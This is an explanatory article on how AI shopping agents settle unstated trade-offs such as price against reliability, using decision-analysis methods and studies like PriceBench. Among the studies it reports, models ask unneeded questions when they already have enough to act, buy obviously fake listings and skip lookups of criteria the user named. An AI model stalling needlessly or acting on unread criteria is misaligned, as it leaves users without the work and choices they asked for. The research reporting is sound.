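# Flagging trade-offs between competing criteria, such as price against reliability, before an AI agent chooses

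## What a trade-off is and what a weight means

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on a person's behalf, such as finding and buying a product. People usually describe such a task in a sentence or two, naming several things they want but not how much of one they would give up to get more of another. When no option is best in every respect, the agent cannot choose without settling this trade-off. Decision analysis, which draws on operations research, economics and psychology, has studied such choices since the 1960s, and its basic concepts apply to AI agents with little change.

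Consider a user who asks an agent for "a reliable dishwasher at a good price". Suppose the agent finds four machines:

| Machine | Price | Chance of failure within five years |
|---|---|---|
| A | $380 | 18% |
| B | $520 | 8% |
| C | $690 | 5% |
| D | $560 | 12% |

The user has named two criteria, price and reliability. A criterion is something the user wants from the choice, together with the measure used for it. Price is easy to measure, but reliability is harder. The agent has taken it to mean a low chance of failure within five years, but the user might have meant a machine that lasts fifteen years or one that any local technician can repair. Each criterion has a range, which is the gap between its worst and best levels among the options. Here the ranges are $310 for price and 13 percentage points for failure risk.

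Machine D costs $40 more than B and fails more often, so nobody who cares only about these two criteria would buy it. Decision analysts call D a dominated option, meaning that another option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. D can be ruled out only if the table contains everything the user cares about. The British government manual *Multi-criteria analysis* recommends asking, before discarding a dominated option, whether it has some advantage that the criteria leave out. For example, D might be the only one of the four that fits under the counter. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) contains an example in which two of the six options are dominated, but dropping them would be premature because the table omits cost.

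A, B and C remain, and none of them dominates another. Going from A to B costs $140 and lowers the failure risk by 10 points. Going from B to C costs another $170 and lowers it by 3 more. All three fit the user's words about equally well. Keeney and Raiffa (1976), in *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, a chapter of *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, observe that complex problems often have no option that beats the rest on every objective, and that removing the dominated options generally leaves the conflict in place.

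A hard limit, which is a requirement that no gain on another criterion can offset, would narrow the options further. If the user had written "under $600", C would be ruled out, however rarely it breaks down. A hard limit differs from a very heavy weight on price because, under any weight, a large enough gain in reliability can make up for an extra dollar. The user in the example set no such limit, so the agent has to trade price against reliability.

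### Scoring the machines

The standard tool for trading is the additive value function. It turns an option x into a single number:

V(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x)

Each vᵢ is a score for one criterion, from 0 at the worst level in the range to 1 at the best. Each wᵢ is the weight of that criterion, and the weights sum to 1. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) describes this as the most common way to evaluate options on several criteria.

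For the dishwashers, take the simplest scores, which rise in a straight line from worst to best. The price score is (690 − price) ÷ 310 and the risk score is (18 − failure risk) ÷ 13. With a weight of 0.5 on each criterion the results are:

| Machine | Price score | Risk score | Total at a price weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

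B wins comfortably, but the user never asked for equal weights. At a price weight of 0.7, A wins with 0.70 against 0.61 for B, and at a price weight of 0.2, C wins with 0.80 against 0.73 for B. The best option changes at certain weights between these two, called breakpoints. An agent can therefore calculate correctly and choose any of the three machines, depending on a weight that the user did not supply and would probably find hard to interpret.

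### A weight is a trade-off rate in disguise

The number becomes easier to interpret after a little algebra. In the formula, one dollar off the price adds w(price) ÷ 310 to the total, and one point off the failure risk adds w(risk) ÷ 13. The price of one point of risk is the number of dollars that adds the same amount:

dollars per point = (w(risk) ÷ w(price)) × (310 ÷ 13)

Choosing equal weights for these machines, with price at 0.5, means deciding that the user would pay at most about $23.85 to lower the chance of a breakdown by one percentage point, say from 9% to 8%. A price weight of 0.7 lowers this amount, called the trade-off rate, to about $10, and a price weight of 0.2 raises it to about $95. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines the underlying idea, a value trade-off, as the gain on one objective that makes up for a loss on another.

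The calculation can also be done in dollars. Adding $23.85 to each machine's price for every point of failure risk gives $809 for A, $711 for B and $809 for C. The ranking is the same as before, including the tie between A and C, and B's lead is now about $98. Smith and Dyer discuss this willingness-to-pay form and show that, under its usual simplifying assumptions, it is also an additive value function. It is easier for users to judge, because few people could say whether 0.5 is the right weight for price, while most could at least begin to consider whether they would pay $24 to avoid one chance in a hundred of a breakdown.

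The formula depends on the price and risk ranges, so adding an option can change the recommendation even if the weights stay the same. Suppose the agent searches a little longer and adds a luxury machine at $1,200 with a failure risk of 4%. The price range grows to $820 and the risk range to 14 points, so equal weights now stand for $58.57 per point instead of $23.85. C now beats B, 0.775 to 0.772, and the luxury machine ties with A for last place. The recommendation has changed even though the agent has learned nothing new about the user. To keep the rate at $23.85, the agent would have had to raise the price weight to about 0.71.

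A weight has no meaning apart from the range it belongs to, so asking "How important is price to you?" is a poor way to set one. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, compares weights to exchange rates between criteria and argues that bare questions about importance are meaningless even though people readily answer them. A person can sensibly say how much they would pay for a safety feature that saves a given number of lives, but the question of whether money or lives are "more important" has no answer that an agent could put into a formula.

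*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) shows how a narrow price range can distort a choice, using three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer considers price very important and gives it a weight of 0.7. When the scores stretch the $200 gap over the full scale, the cheapest car wins, although it is worse than the most expensive one on fuel economy, performance and style. When Monat adjusts the weights for the narrow price range, the weight of price falls to about 0.18 and the most expensive car wins by a wide margin. Monat prefers to set the ends of each scale by the range the buyer has in mind in general, regardless of what is on the shortlist. The scale then stays the same when the agent adds an option, though the weight still refers to a range, which is now wider.

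*Multi-criteria analysis* gives the example of a family choosing a toaster. The father cares most about even toasting, but his elder daughter points out that every toaster on the shortlist toasts well, so the remaining difference hardly matters. The family therefore gives evenness half the weight of the £12 gap in price. The father still cares most about even toasting, but the weights reflect how much the difference between the worst and best available options matters on each criterion. Swing weighting, a standard method of asking people for weights, is based on this comparison.

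### When it is legitimate to add scores

Adding scores is valid only if an additive value function can represent the user's preferences. Smith and Dyer explain that, with three or more criteria, such a function exists if and only if the criteria are mutually preferentially independent. This means that the rate at which the user would trade some criteria against each other does not depend on the levels of the rest.

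Warranties could easily break this condition. A user buying a machine with no warranty might pay $25 to take a point off the failure risk. If both machines came with a five-year warranty covering every repair, the same user might pay only $5 for that point, to avoid the nuisance of a breakdown. No fixed set of weights on price, failure risk and warranty can represent both answers. According to the Government Analysis Function, the usual sign of this problem is that a person hesitates to state a preference because "it depends" on some other criterion. The guide advises analysts to take that hesitation seriously, and an agent should too.

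Often the fix is simply to merge the criteria. Morton gives the example of a house buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby but gains little from the second once the first is there. The two criteria can be replaced by one, access to exercise. Likewise, an agent could merge failure risk and warranty into the chance of a breakdown that the user has to pay for. Where merging doesn't work, the agent needs a formula that lets the criteria interact. Health economists use one when they multiply length of life by its quality, since an extension of zero length is worth nothing in any state of health.

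The dishwasher request has only two criteria, and there the condition changes. Preferential independence now requires only that the user prefer a lower price at any given failure risk and a lower failure risk at any given price, which is true of nearly everyone and too weak to justify addition. Smith and Dyer note that two criteria need a further condition, known as corresponding tradeoffs. Morton sets out a condition of this kind, and it is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that for some user:

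- paying $500 instead of $400 is exactly worth a cut in failure risk from 18% to 12%;
- paying $500 instead of $400 is also exactly worth a cut from 10% to 5%;
- paying $680 instead of $600 is exactly worth the cut from 18% to 12%.

Then paying $680 instead of $600 must also be exactly worth the cut from 10% to 5%. If the user disagrees, no additive function fits.

The straight-line scores are a separate, stronger assumption. A user might replace a failed machine with an identical one and mind nothing about a breakdown except that bill. Each point of failure risk then costs this user one percent of the price, or $3.80 on machine A and $6.90 on machine C. An additive function still exists, but its scores follow curves, and no single dollar rate is right across the table. Smith and Dyer's example shows how hard it is to find the curves by asking. A person who values life by multiplying its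 quality by the square root of its length would naturally give 0.6 as the midpoint between a quality of 0.2 and a quality of 1.0, but the additive form needs 0.447. In addition to checking preferential independence, Smith and Dyer recommend checking whether an improvement on one criterion is worth the same at every level of the others.

*Multi-criteria analysis* treats straight lines as good enough for many practical applications. They probably are for dishwashers whose prices differ by a few hundred dollars, but they could mislead for a house. In one of Morton's examples, a £40,000 saving is worth 50 points to a buyer at the top of the price range and only about 30 at the bottom.

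### Origins, and what changes with an agent

The additive model is older than its use in practical advice. In lecture slides, Bouyssou traces its theory to the economist Gérard Debreu and the psychologists Duncan Luce and John Tukey. Raiffa (1969) presented techniques for assessing options with many interdependent attributes in *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, and tried them on transport and medical problems. Keeney and Raiffa's book followed in 1976, and *Multi-criteria analysis* credits it with the first complete exposition of the method. Ward Edwards and Detlof von Winterfeldt brought in the psychology of how people make such judgements, and Morton calls their 1986 textbook seminal.

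All of them had in mind an analyst working with a client, often over several meetings. Bouyssou contrasts that setting with recommendation systems, where nobody analyses the user's objectives, the attributes and options are whatever the data contain, and access to the user is limited. An AI agent with a one-line request is much more like a recommendation system, although it can ask the user questions, which most such systems cannot. If it asks too many, the user would rather have chosen the dishwasher without its help.

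That scarcity determines the order of the agent's work. The agent first tests whether the choice depends on the weights, because if one machine won under every weighting compatible with the request, there would be nothing to ask. If it does, the agent judges whether the difference is material, meaning large enough for the user to care about. It then decides whether to ask the user for the trade-off rate or to state the rate it has assumed and let the user object. If it asks, it must use questions that a person can answer about actual dollars and breakdowns, then check the answers against one another before it spends the money.

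## What agents do when nobody states the weights

An AI agent that receives no weights still has to choose, and its choices imply weights. This is silent weighting, in which the agent trades one criterion for another at a rate the user neither gave nor saw. Economists have long inferred such rates from what people buy. Several research groups have now applied the same methods to large language models, which make the decisions inside most agents. They find that models given the same options and request trade one criterion for another at very different rates.

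### Recovering the weights from hotel bookings

The most detailed measurements come from *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), which tested 28 models from eight providers on 3,600 hotel-booking tasks. The tasks draw on 179 real hotels in New York City, priced from $45 to $1,650 a night. Half the tasks offer two hotels and half offer three. For each hotel, the model sees a card with ten attributes, including price, star rating, guest review score, neighbourhood and cancellation terms. The model must book a one-night stay by replying with a single letter, and the prompt mentions no budget or preferences. Each task runs twice, with the hotels in a different order the second time.

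In one task, a three-star hotel with a review score of 8.0 costs $148 and a four-star hotel with a score of 8.2 costs $281. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 took the cheaper one, and Phi-4 Mini took the dearer one. A single choice like this reveals little, since it could have turned on the stars, the neighbourhood or the price. But prices and review scores change each time a hotel appears, so thousands of choices are enough to separate the influences. For the two-hotel tasks Kireyev does this with a logit model, the standard tool for studying choices between options:

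Pr(A) = σ(c + β(price) × [ln price(A) − ln price(B)] + β(review) × [review(A) − review(B)] + …)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The constant c measures any tendency to choose whichever hotel comes first. The rest of the bracket is the difference between two additive value functions, the kind of formula used to score the dishwashers. The coefficients serve as weights, except that each applies to one unit of an attribute rather than to its whole range.

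Dividing one coefficient by another gives a trade-off rate. The formula uses the logarithm of price, so an extra dollar matters less when a room is expensive. Kireyev therefore quotes rates at $250 a night. In one run, GPT-5.4 Mini had a review coefficient of 3.69 and a price coefficient of −4.34, which gives a rate of about $212 for one extra point on the ten-point review scale (3.69 ÷ 4.34 × 250). Economists call this willingness to pay, though for a model it describes a pattern in its choices and doesn't imply that the model wants anything.

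Dividing one coefficient by another also removes the effect of how consistently a model chooses. The coefficients are all large when a model chooses very consistently and small when it chooses almost at random, but their ratio can be the same in both cases.

Among the 20 models with well-measured coefficients, the extra amount a model would pay for one more review point ranged from $68 for Gemma2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini, a ratio of roughly 16 to 1 (95% confidence interval 11.7 to 23.7). On the two-hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 and Phi-4 Mini chose from the same hotels, but GPT-5.4's bookings averaged $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini's averaged $393.

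Models from the same family also differed. GPT-5.4 paid $107 for a review point, the smaller Mini $222, and the smallest, Nano, $500. An operator who moves an agent to a cheaper model in the same family to save on computing could therefore change what its users buy. When Kireyev compared the results with a public index of general ability, the higher-scoring models chose more consistently (a correlation of 0.63), but willingness to pay showed no clear relation to the score.

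Some models gave weight to things that a user might never think to mention. Of the 23 models that responded to the hotels' attributes at all, 11 preferred each of the five big chains to an otherwise similar independent hotel. That number fell to seven once Kireyev controlled for neighbourhood, so location explained part of the preference.

The other five models, all small and open-weight, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, chose the first hotel on the list between 88% and 100% of the time. This left no meaningful trade-off rate to estimate. Whoever orders the listings can largely determine which hotel these models book.

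Kireyev then changed the prompt for six models. One version told the model that it was booking for a value-conscious client, and another let it reason in writing before it answered. These are the resulting prices for a review point:

| Model | Plain prompt | Value-conscious client | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | $70 | $215 | $37 |
| Qwen3 4B | $128 | $150 | $56 |
| Gemma3 27B | $209 | $632 | not run |
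| GPT-5.4 Mini | $212 | $427 | $176 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $462 | $748 | $281 |
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,020 | $1,063 | $147 |

Every model paid more for quality when buying for a value-conscious client, though many people would expect such a client to spend less. "Value" can mean a low price or a lot of quality for the money, and "a good price" in the dishwasher request can be read in the same two ways. Every model that tried written reasoning paid less for quality when using it. Written reasoning also narrowed the differences between models, though the five models still ranged from $37 to $281.

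Kireyev compared these rates with those of human travellers by converting published estimates to the same scale. Studies of how review scores affect posted hotel prices imply about $2 to $22 per point, and models of real bookings give anything from zero to $61. Every language model was above that range, and the median, at $269, was more than four times its top. The comparison is rough because hotel prices reflect supply as well as demand, nobody has yet put the PriceBench tasks to people, and the language models were spending imaginary money. The language models seem to favour quality more than most travellers do, but the comparison doesn't show what the right rate would be. The results also cover only hotels in one city, and agents that search the web or talk with the user over several turns may behave differently.

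### A criterion the agent never reads

In PriceBench, all the facts are on the card. A real agent has to look many of them up, and it can settle a trade-off by skipping a lookup. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested this with eight models in a simulated shop called Tool-Lab, Market Business News reports. The models chose between coffee products and had to request each piece of information separately. Wadi and Ma varied how clearly they stated the goal of finding the lowest price per unit of weight, and whether each request was free or cost a simulated $10.

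| Share of sessions ending in the lowest unit price | Free requests | $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Vague goal | 89% | 29% |
| Specific goal | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and requests for information were costly, the models often didn't ask how much coffee was in the package. Suppose one bag costs $9 and holds 250 grams, and another costs $14 and holds 500. The second is cheaper per gram, but an agent that has seen only the prices will probably buy the first.

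In an additive value function, an unread criterion has a weight of zero. An agent that knows nothing about the failure risk of the four dishwashers must assume the same level for all of them, which adds the same amount to every total and leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose the user's request began with the word "reliable", and the listings show prices, but the failure rates are in a repair survey that the agent never opens. The agent buys machine A for $380, which values each percentage point of failure risk at $0.

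This kind of silent weighting is harder to catch than a badly chosen rate. An agent that has read both columns can notice that they conflict, but one that has read only the prices sees a single best machine and has no conflict to report. Its final answer may look reasonable, so catching the problem requires a record of what it looked up, which Tool-Lab provides.

The $10 charge is artificial, and results differed between models. But real agents also use time and computing to look things up, and the simulated charge did far less damage when the goal named the criterion. A clear statement of what the user wants is therefore valuable even without weights.

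### Waiting, walking and a harbour view

PriceBench tests models on hotel choices, where they might behave unusually. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) tested a trade-off between money and inconvenience instead. Six models were each told to act as the assistant of someone who had just arrived for an appointment and could get a refund by waiting. The model had to answer yes or no on the user's behalf. The researchers varied the refund from €0.10 to €1,000 and found the amount at which each model accepted half the time.

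For an hour's wait, that point was €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, €0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B, €5.32 for GPT-4o and €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For a five-kilometre walk, it ranged from €1.64 to €22.25. The spread is even wider than the one for hotels, though all six models are now old.

Small changes in wording also changed the figures. When the user asked in the first person, GPT-4o's price for the hour fell from €5.32 to €2.49 and Gemini's rose from €0.20 to €1.19. Some answers were inconsistent with any trade-off rate. Models sometimes turned down money for waiting zero minutes, although accepting would have left the user better off. The explanation they gave in a follow-up was that such an offer looked suspicious.

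A second group at the University of Antwerp returned to hotels, with features that depend more on taste. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, gave three models 240 choices between pairs of rooms in a Hong Kong hotel. They borrowed the features from a 2015 study by Masiero and colleagues, who had estimated what human guests would pay for each. Three of the six features show the pattern (prices in Hong Kong dollars per night):

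| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models paid less than the guests for the view and more for club access and free cancellation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest, was closest to the human figure on five of the six features. Reusens and colleagues treat the guests' choices as a reference point, not as the correct answer, which seems right because the guests all visited a single hotel.

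The club's high price came partly from the length of its description. The prompt explained that membership included breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the researchers cut that explanation, Llama's price for the club fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. The model was arguably right to value the breakfast, but a seller may still be able to raise the weight an agent gives a feature by writing more about it.

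Tests in ordinary online shopping show similar results. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini recommended different products from an identical selection. Co-author Yash Kanoria says in NerdWallet's *What AI Can (and Can’t) Do for Your Shopping* that preferences on things like price and position "change abruptly from one model to the next". Newer models also differ. For Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog*, a reporter gave three Claude models the same 20 products and only the request "coffee beans", 50 times each. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured the dark roast with the most reviews, while Opus 5 picked a medium roast 48 times.

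### When the prompt states a priority

The obvious remedy is for the user to say what matters most. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested this with real offers from Amazon sellers competing to sell the same product at different prices, delivery times and seller ratings. Without guidance, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B leaned more towards price, and Mistral Nemo towards ratings. Telling GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price raised how often it chose the cheapest offer from 48.4% to 70%. Telling it to prioritise delivery time raised how often it chose the fastest offer from 53.9% to 69.3%, though it did somewhat worse on price.

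So the instruction worked, but it is hard to say how well. In the remaining 30% of cases, the model may have ignored the instruction, or it may have sensibly rejected a seller with terrible ratings who was only a few cents cheaper. "Prioritise price" doesn't specify how large a saving must be to make up for worse ratings, so neither the user nor the researcher can tell which cases were mistakes.

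Models can also take a user's stated priorities much too far. Reusens and colleagues told their models that the user was a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro then chose the cheaper room every time, and the other two did so in more than 95% of cases. That follows the instruction literally, but even a poor student might pay a few dollars more for a booking that can be cancelled. Cost barely affected Gemini's choices for a business traveller whose company was paying and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. Its implied price for club access rose to HK$92,562 a night, almost 29 times the price of the most expensive room in the experiment.

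Past purchases had similar effects. Three examples in which the user had chosen the more expensive room multiplied the price the agent put on club access by 6 to 10, depending on the model. The agent would have seen the same examples if the user had found each choice nearly even and happened to pick the expensive room.

Naming one criterion can also lead an agent to neglect another that the user took for granted. Most people who ask for good value, for example, presumably also want a real seller. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* describes a test in which nine recent models shopped for presents. One listing in ten was an obvious fake with a perfect rating and an absurdly low price. The models bought it in 19% of trips when the shopper stated no preference and in 53% when the shopper asked for the best value.

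### Whether a default is good enough

A reasonable objection to all this is that people delegate a purchase so that they don't have to think about it. A good human assistant would buy the dishwasher without first asking how much more the buyer would pay for fewer breakdowns. On this view, a sensible default is what people want from an agent, and differences between models are no more alarming than differences between human assistants.

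The objection holds if the default is close to the user's own rate. It will be for some users, but people differ too much for one rate to suit them all. Kireyev calculates from earlier research on tourists that price sensitivity varied about fourfold between groups, and that 28% of the tourists were in a group that hardly responded to price. The models vary more than that, and users have no reason to pick a model whose rate happens to match theirs.

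In the dishwasher example, machine A is the best choice for a buyer who would pay $10 to avoid each point of failure risk, and machine C is best for one who would pay $95. A less than tenfold difference in that rate therefore covers every machine a sensible buyer might choose. Nobody has measured the rates models apply to dishwashers, but if they vary as widely as the rates for hotel reviews, the model used could easily determine which machine the agent picks.

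Newer models may come closer to typical buyers, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in Hong Kong. The present-buying test is less encouraging, because with the fake listing removed, the best-rated product made up 78% of purchases and a cheaper one only 16%. The test used a single set of invented shelves, but such a default would serve a shopper on a tight budget badly.

A default should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed, but the evidence on whether it does is mixed. In PriceBench, the models that paid most for quality under one prompt generally did so under the others, so their order was fairly stable. But the dollar rates changed a great deal between prompts, and the rate determines which machine a model chooses. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's choices did not change when a percentage appeared as a fraction, but shifted strongly when the same fact appeared as a loss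 instead of a gain. A listing that said 92% of machines were still running after five years might therefore do better than one that said 8% had failed.

The order of the options can affect an agent's choice more than their content. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, asked models in the roles of patients, physicians and managers to choose between ways of running an emergency department that differed in waiting time and opening hours. Once the researchers knew which option came first, those differences helped to predict the choice in only two of six combinations of model and role. Order also affects stronger models. The nine that shopped for presents bought the fake in 65% of trips when it was first on the list and 34% when it was not. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, conclude that exposure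 to this bias depends on how the agent is configured, so developers can probably reduce it.

Switching models can also change what an agent chooses. If an agent that valued a one-point reduction in failure risk at $20 were moved to a sibling model, and the two models' valuations differed by the same factor as those of GPT-5.4 and Nano, the new value would be about $93. The agent would look the same to the user but would choose machine C instead of B, at an extra cost of $170.

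All of this would matter less if users knew the rate and could object to it. An employer can learn a human assistant's habits over a few errands and ask about them, but the user of an agent sees only one purchase at a time. Kireyev's results show that users can't infer a model's rate from its provider or general ability. Asking the model directly may not reveal it either. Khan and colleagues also compared the news outlets, journals and shops that models said they preferred with those they favoured in practice, and the agreement varied widely. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, appeared to prefer news sources with fewer followers when asked outright, but gave more weight to higher follower counts when it chose between articles.

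Agents can still give a useful reason for their choice. The test with coffee beans required a one-sentence reason, and Opus 5 wrote that "with no stated preferences, a medium roast is the safest crowd-pleaser". A shopper who dislikes medium roast could correct that in a few words. Few agents give a reason like this unprompted. In the test with presents, the models could ask the shopper questions before buying. They wrote 315 times that a deal looked suspicious, but asked a question in only ten of those cases, always about the size of a pair of slippers.

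A company that runs a shopping agent could set the default itself instead of leaving it to the model. It could write a rate such as $25 per point of failure risk into the agent's instructions, keep it when the model changes, and show it to users. How faithfully models would follow such a rate is unknown, because these experiments used words, personas and past purchases to steer them, not a dollar rate.

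## Checking whether the choice depends on the weights

An agent's trade-off rate may come from the habits of its model or from a company's instructions. Either way, it matters only if another rate that the user might hold would lead to a different purchase. The agent can check this before it asks the user anything, in four steps:

1. Remove the options that break a hard limit.
2. Remove the options that another remaining option dominates.
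3. Turn what the user has said about the trade-off into limits on the weights.
4. Find out whether one option is best under every weighting within those limits.

The agent has to apply the user's hard limits before it discards dominated options. Machine B dominates D, but suppose the user needs a dishwasher by Friday and B can't arrive until Monday. An agent that has already discarded D is left with only A and C, although neither of them dominates D.

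Sometimes no option meets the hard limits. If the user will spend at most $600 and accept a failure risk of at most 6%, none of the four dishwashers qualifies, and knowing the weights wouldn't help. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) says the agent should then propose the least burdensome change to the limits that the user permits. Here, the agent could propose raising the price limit by $90, which would make C eligible, or the risk limit by two percentage points, which would make B eligible.

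### Finding the breakpoints

With two criteria, the last step needs only division. The agent lists the undominated machines from cheapest to dearest and works out what each step up the list costs per point of risk removed. The step from A to B costs $14 a point ($140 ÷ 10), and the step from B to C about $56.67 ($170 ÷ 3). These two rates are the breakpoints:

| What the user would pay per point | Price weight | Best machine |
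|---|---|---|
| Less than $14 | Above 0.63 | A |
| $14 to $56.67 | 0.30 to 0.63 | B |
| More than $56.67 | Below 0.30 | C |

Adding the $1,200 luxury machine creates a third breakpoint at $510. The first two breakpoints keep the same dollar values, but their price weights change to about 0.81 and 0.51.

Two people can therefore make the same request and need different machines. A might suit someone who lives alone and doesn't mind washing up by hand for a week, and C might suit a family of six. An agent that buys B for both of them serves neither well, even though B looks like a sensible compromise.

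An undominated option can still have no rate at which it is best. With B unavailable, going from A to D costs $30 a point, but going from D to C costs only about $18.57 a point. As long as the scores are linear, anyone willing to pay for the step to D would prefer to go on to C, so no user would want D.

Medical researchers routinely report breakpoints when weighing a drug's benefits against its risks. *Benefit-risk assessment of traditional Chinese medicine preparations of sinomenine* compared an arthritis drug alone with a combination treatment. The combination was ahead when benefits had 60% of the weight, and the result changed only when that share fell below 40%. The researchers took this 20-point gap as a sign of stability. *Methodological comparisons for benefit-risk assessment in complex decision-making* compared the drug rimonabant with a placebo and found that small adjustments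 to the weights changed the preferred treatment.

Whether a gap of 20 points is reassuring depends on how much people differ. The price sensitivity of Kireyev's tourists varied fourfold. If dishwasher buyers' rates varied as much and centred on the rate that equal weights imply, they would run from about $12 to $48, with price weights from one third to two thirds. A would then suit some buyers best, and B the rest. An agent that starts from equal weights should therefore compare the distance to the breakpoint with how far real users' weights might lie from 0.5.

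### Testing every admissible weighting

The agent can infer from the words "reliable" and "good price" only that both weights are above zero, so all three machines remain possible. Usually the agent knows a little more. Suppose the user said in an earlier conversation about appliances that cutting risk by two points would be worth an extra $60, but cutting it by four points would not be worth an extra $200. If those remarks carry over to dishwashers, the rate is between $30 and $50 per point.

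The admissible weights are those that fit everything the user has said. Here, the price weight must lie between about 0.32 and 0.44, and B is the best option across that range, so B is a robust choice. The agent has no reason to ask for a more precise rate, even though it still doesn't know the rate to within $20.

With more criteria there is no single list of breakpoints, and the agent needs a general test. It takes two options, a and b, and writes down the difference between their scores on each criterion, counting a difference as positive where a is ahead. If x stands for these differences and w for the weights, the lead of a over b is:

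w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The agent then finds the smallest and largest values of this lead over all admissible weights. It finds each by solving a linear program, a standard calculation that minimizes or maximizes a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. If both values are positive, a is better for all admissible weights, and if both are negative, b is. If one is negative and the other positive, the better option depends on the exact weights, which the request doesn't specify.

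B scores 0.45 lower than A on price and 0.77 higher on risk. With no limits on the weights, B's overall lead over A can be anything from −0.45 to +0.77. The user's remarks narrow that range to between +0.23 and +0.38. They also narrow B's lead over C from between −0.23 and +0.55 to between +0.02 and +0.11. Both narrowed ranges are entirely above zero, so B wins both comparisons.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to AI models that grade answers on several criteria. In one simple case, four criteria each record only which answer is better, as +1, 0 or −1, and their weights must sum to 1, with each between 0.20 and 0.40. An answer that is ahead on three criteria and behind on one always wins, because even if the criterion it trails on gets the maximum weight of 0.40, the other three together get 0.60. If it is ahead on only two, tied on one and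 behind on one, its lead can shrink to zero, so the test is inconclusive.

Different limits on the weights can change these results. Pan and colleagues also tried limits that let safety take up to 0.55 of the weight and the other criteria fall as low as 0.10. An answer that was better on everything except safety could then lose by 0.10, so it no longer counted as the winner under the test.

The limits should also keep every weight above zero. If the price weight can be zero, a machine that matches B's failure risk but costs $10 more ties with B at that weight, so the test can't confirm that B is strictly better. Pan and colleagues recommend a small positive minimum for each weight to avoid this.

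The test is part of robust ordinal regression, a method that Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008) introduced in *Ordinal regression revisited*. In their terms, option *a* is necessarily preferred to option *b* if *a* scores at least as high under every value function that fits the user's statements, and possibly preferred if it does so under at least one. When the user has said nothing, necessary preference is the same as dominance. Each informative comparison adds necessary preferences and removes possible ones, until the two sets are the same. Analysts had already tested options against sets of weights. Salo and Hämäläinen list a dozen methods of this kind in *Preference Programming*.

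Greco and colleagues also let the scores vary. Their test covers every additive value function in which improving on a criterion never lowers an option's value. It is more cautious because it doesn't assume that value is linear. Suppose a user would pay $60 to cut the failure risk from 6% to 4%. If value is linear, the user would pay at least $30 per percentage point at any level of risk, which rules out A. Without that assumption, we can't infer what the user would pay to cut the risk from 18% to 8%. The test can still rule out A if the user would choose a $550 machine with a 9% risk over it. That user must also choose B over A, because B is both cheaper and more reliable than the $550 machine.

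### How far to trust the result

A robust choice can still be wrong if the statements behind it are wrong. Pan and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a set of human judgements in which people compared pairs of AI answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also picked an overall favourite. They used up to four earlier choices by each of 80 people to limit that person's weights. The limits settled 110 more of 4,847 later comparisons than dominance alone. Where the person had a clear favourite, these extra verdicts contradicted it in 16 of 106 cases, or 15%, compared with 0.7% for verdicts based on dominance.

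For two of the 80 people, no weights fitted all the choices. Nor would any weights fit a dishwasher buyer who would pay $60 for two points but refuse to pay $100 for ten, since no price per point is both above $30 and below $10. Greco and colleagues list possible causes, including a slip, unstable preferences, a criterion that nobody mentioned and preferences that no additive function can represent. Until the agent resolves the contradiction, no weights are admissible and the test is meaningless.

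The agent should calculate whether the choice depends on the weights instead of relying on a language model's judgment. Li and colleagues tested models without tools on 4,320 problems, such as choosing apartments and scheduling meetings. Each model had to decide whether to act, ask a question or propose a change to the limits. GPT-6-Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of cases, but 303 of its 321 errors came on problems where it already had enough information to act. The same was true of 468 of Claude-5-Sonnet's 551 errors. In the shopping tests, by contrast, models almost never asked questions.

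The difference is probably largely due to the prompts, since the study by Li and colleagues listed asking as one of the possible responses. They also built pairs of similar problems in which only one problem in each pair called for a question or a changed limit. GPT-6-Astra got both right in 76.7% of pairs under the original instructions and in 98.3% when the instructions spelled out what each kind of response must contain. A decision about whether the weights matter shouldn't depend on how the answer format is worded, and using a linear program removes that dependence.

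### Counting how often each option wins

You can also draw thousands of sets of weights at random and count how often each option comes first. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, developed this approach for groups whose members would rather not state their preferences. It also gives the typical weights that would make each option best, which can help people recognise their own priorities.

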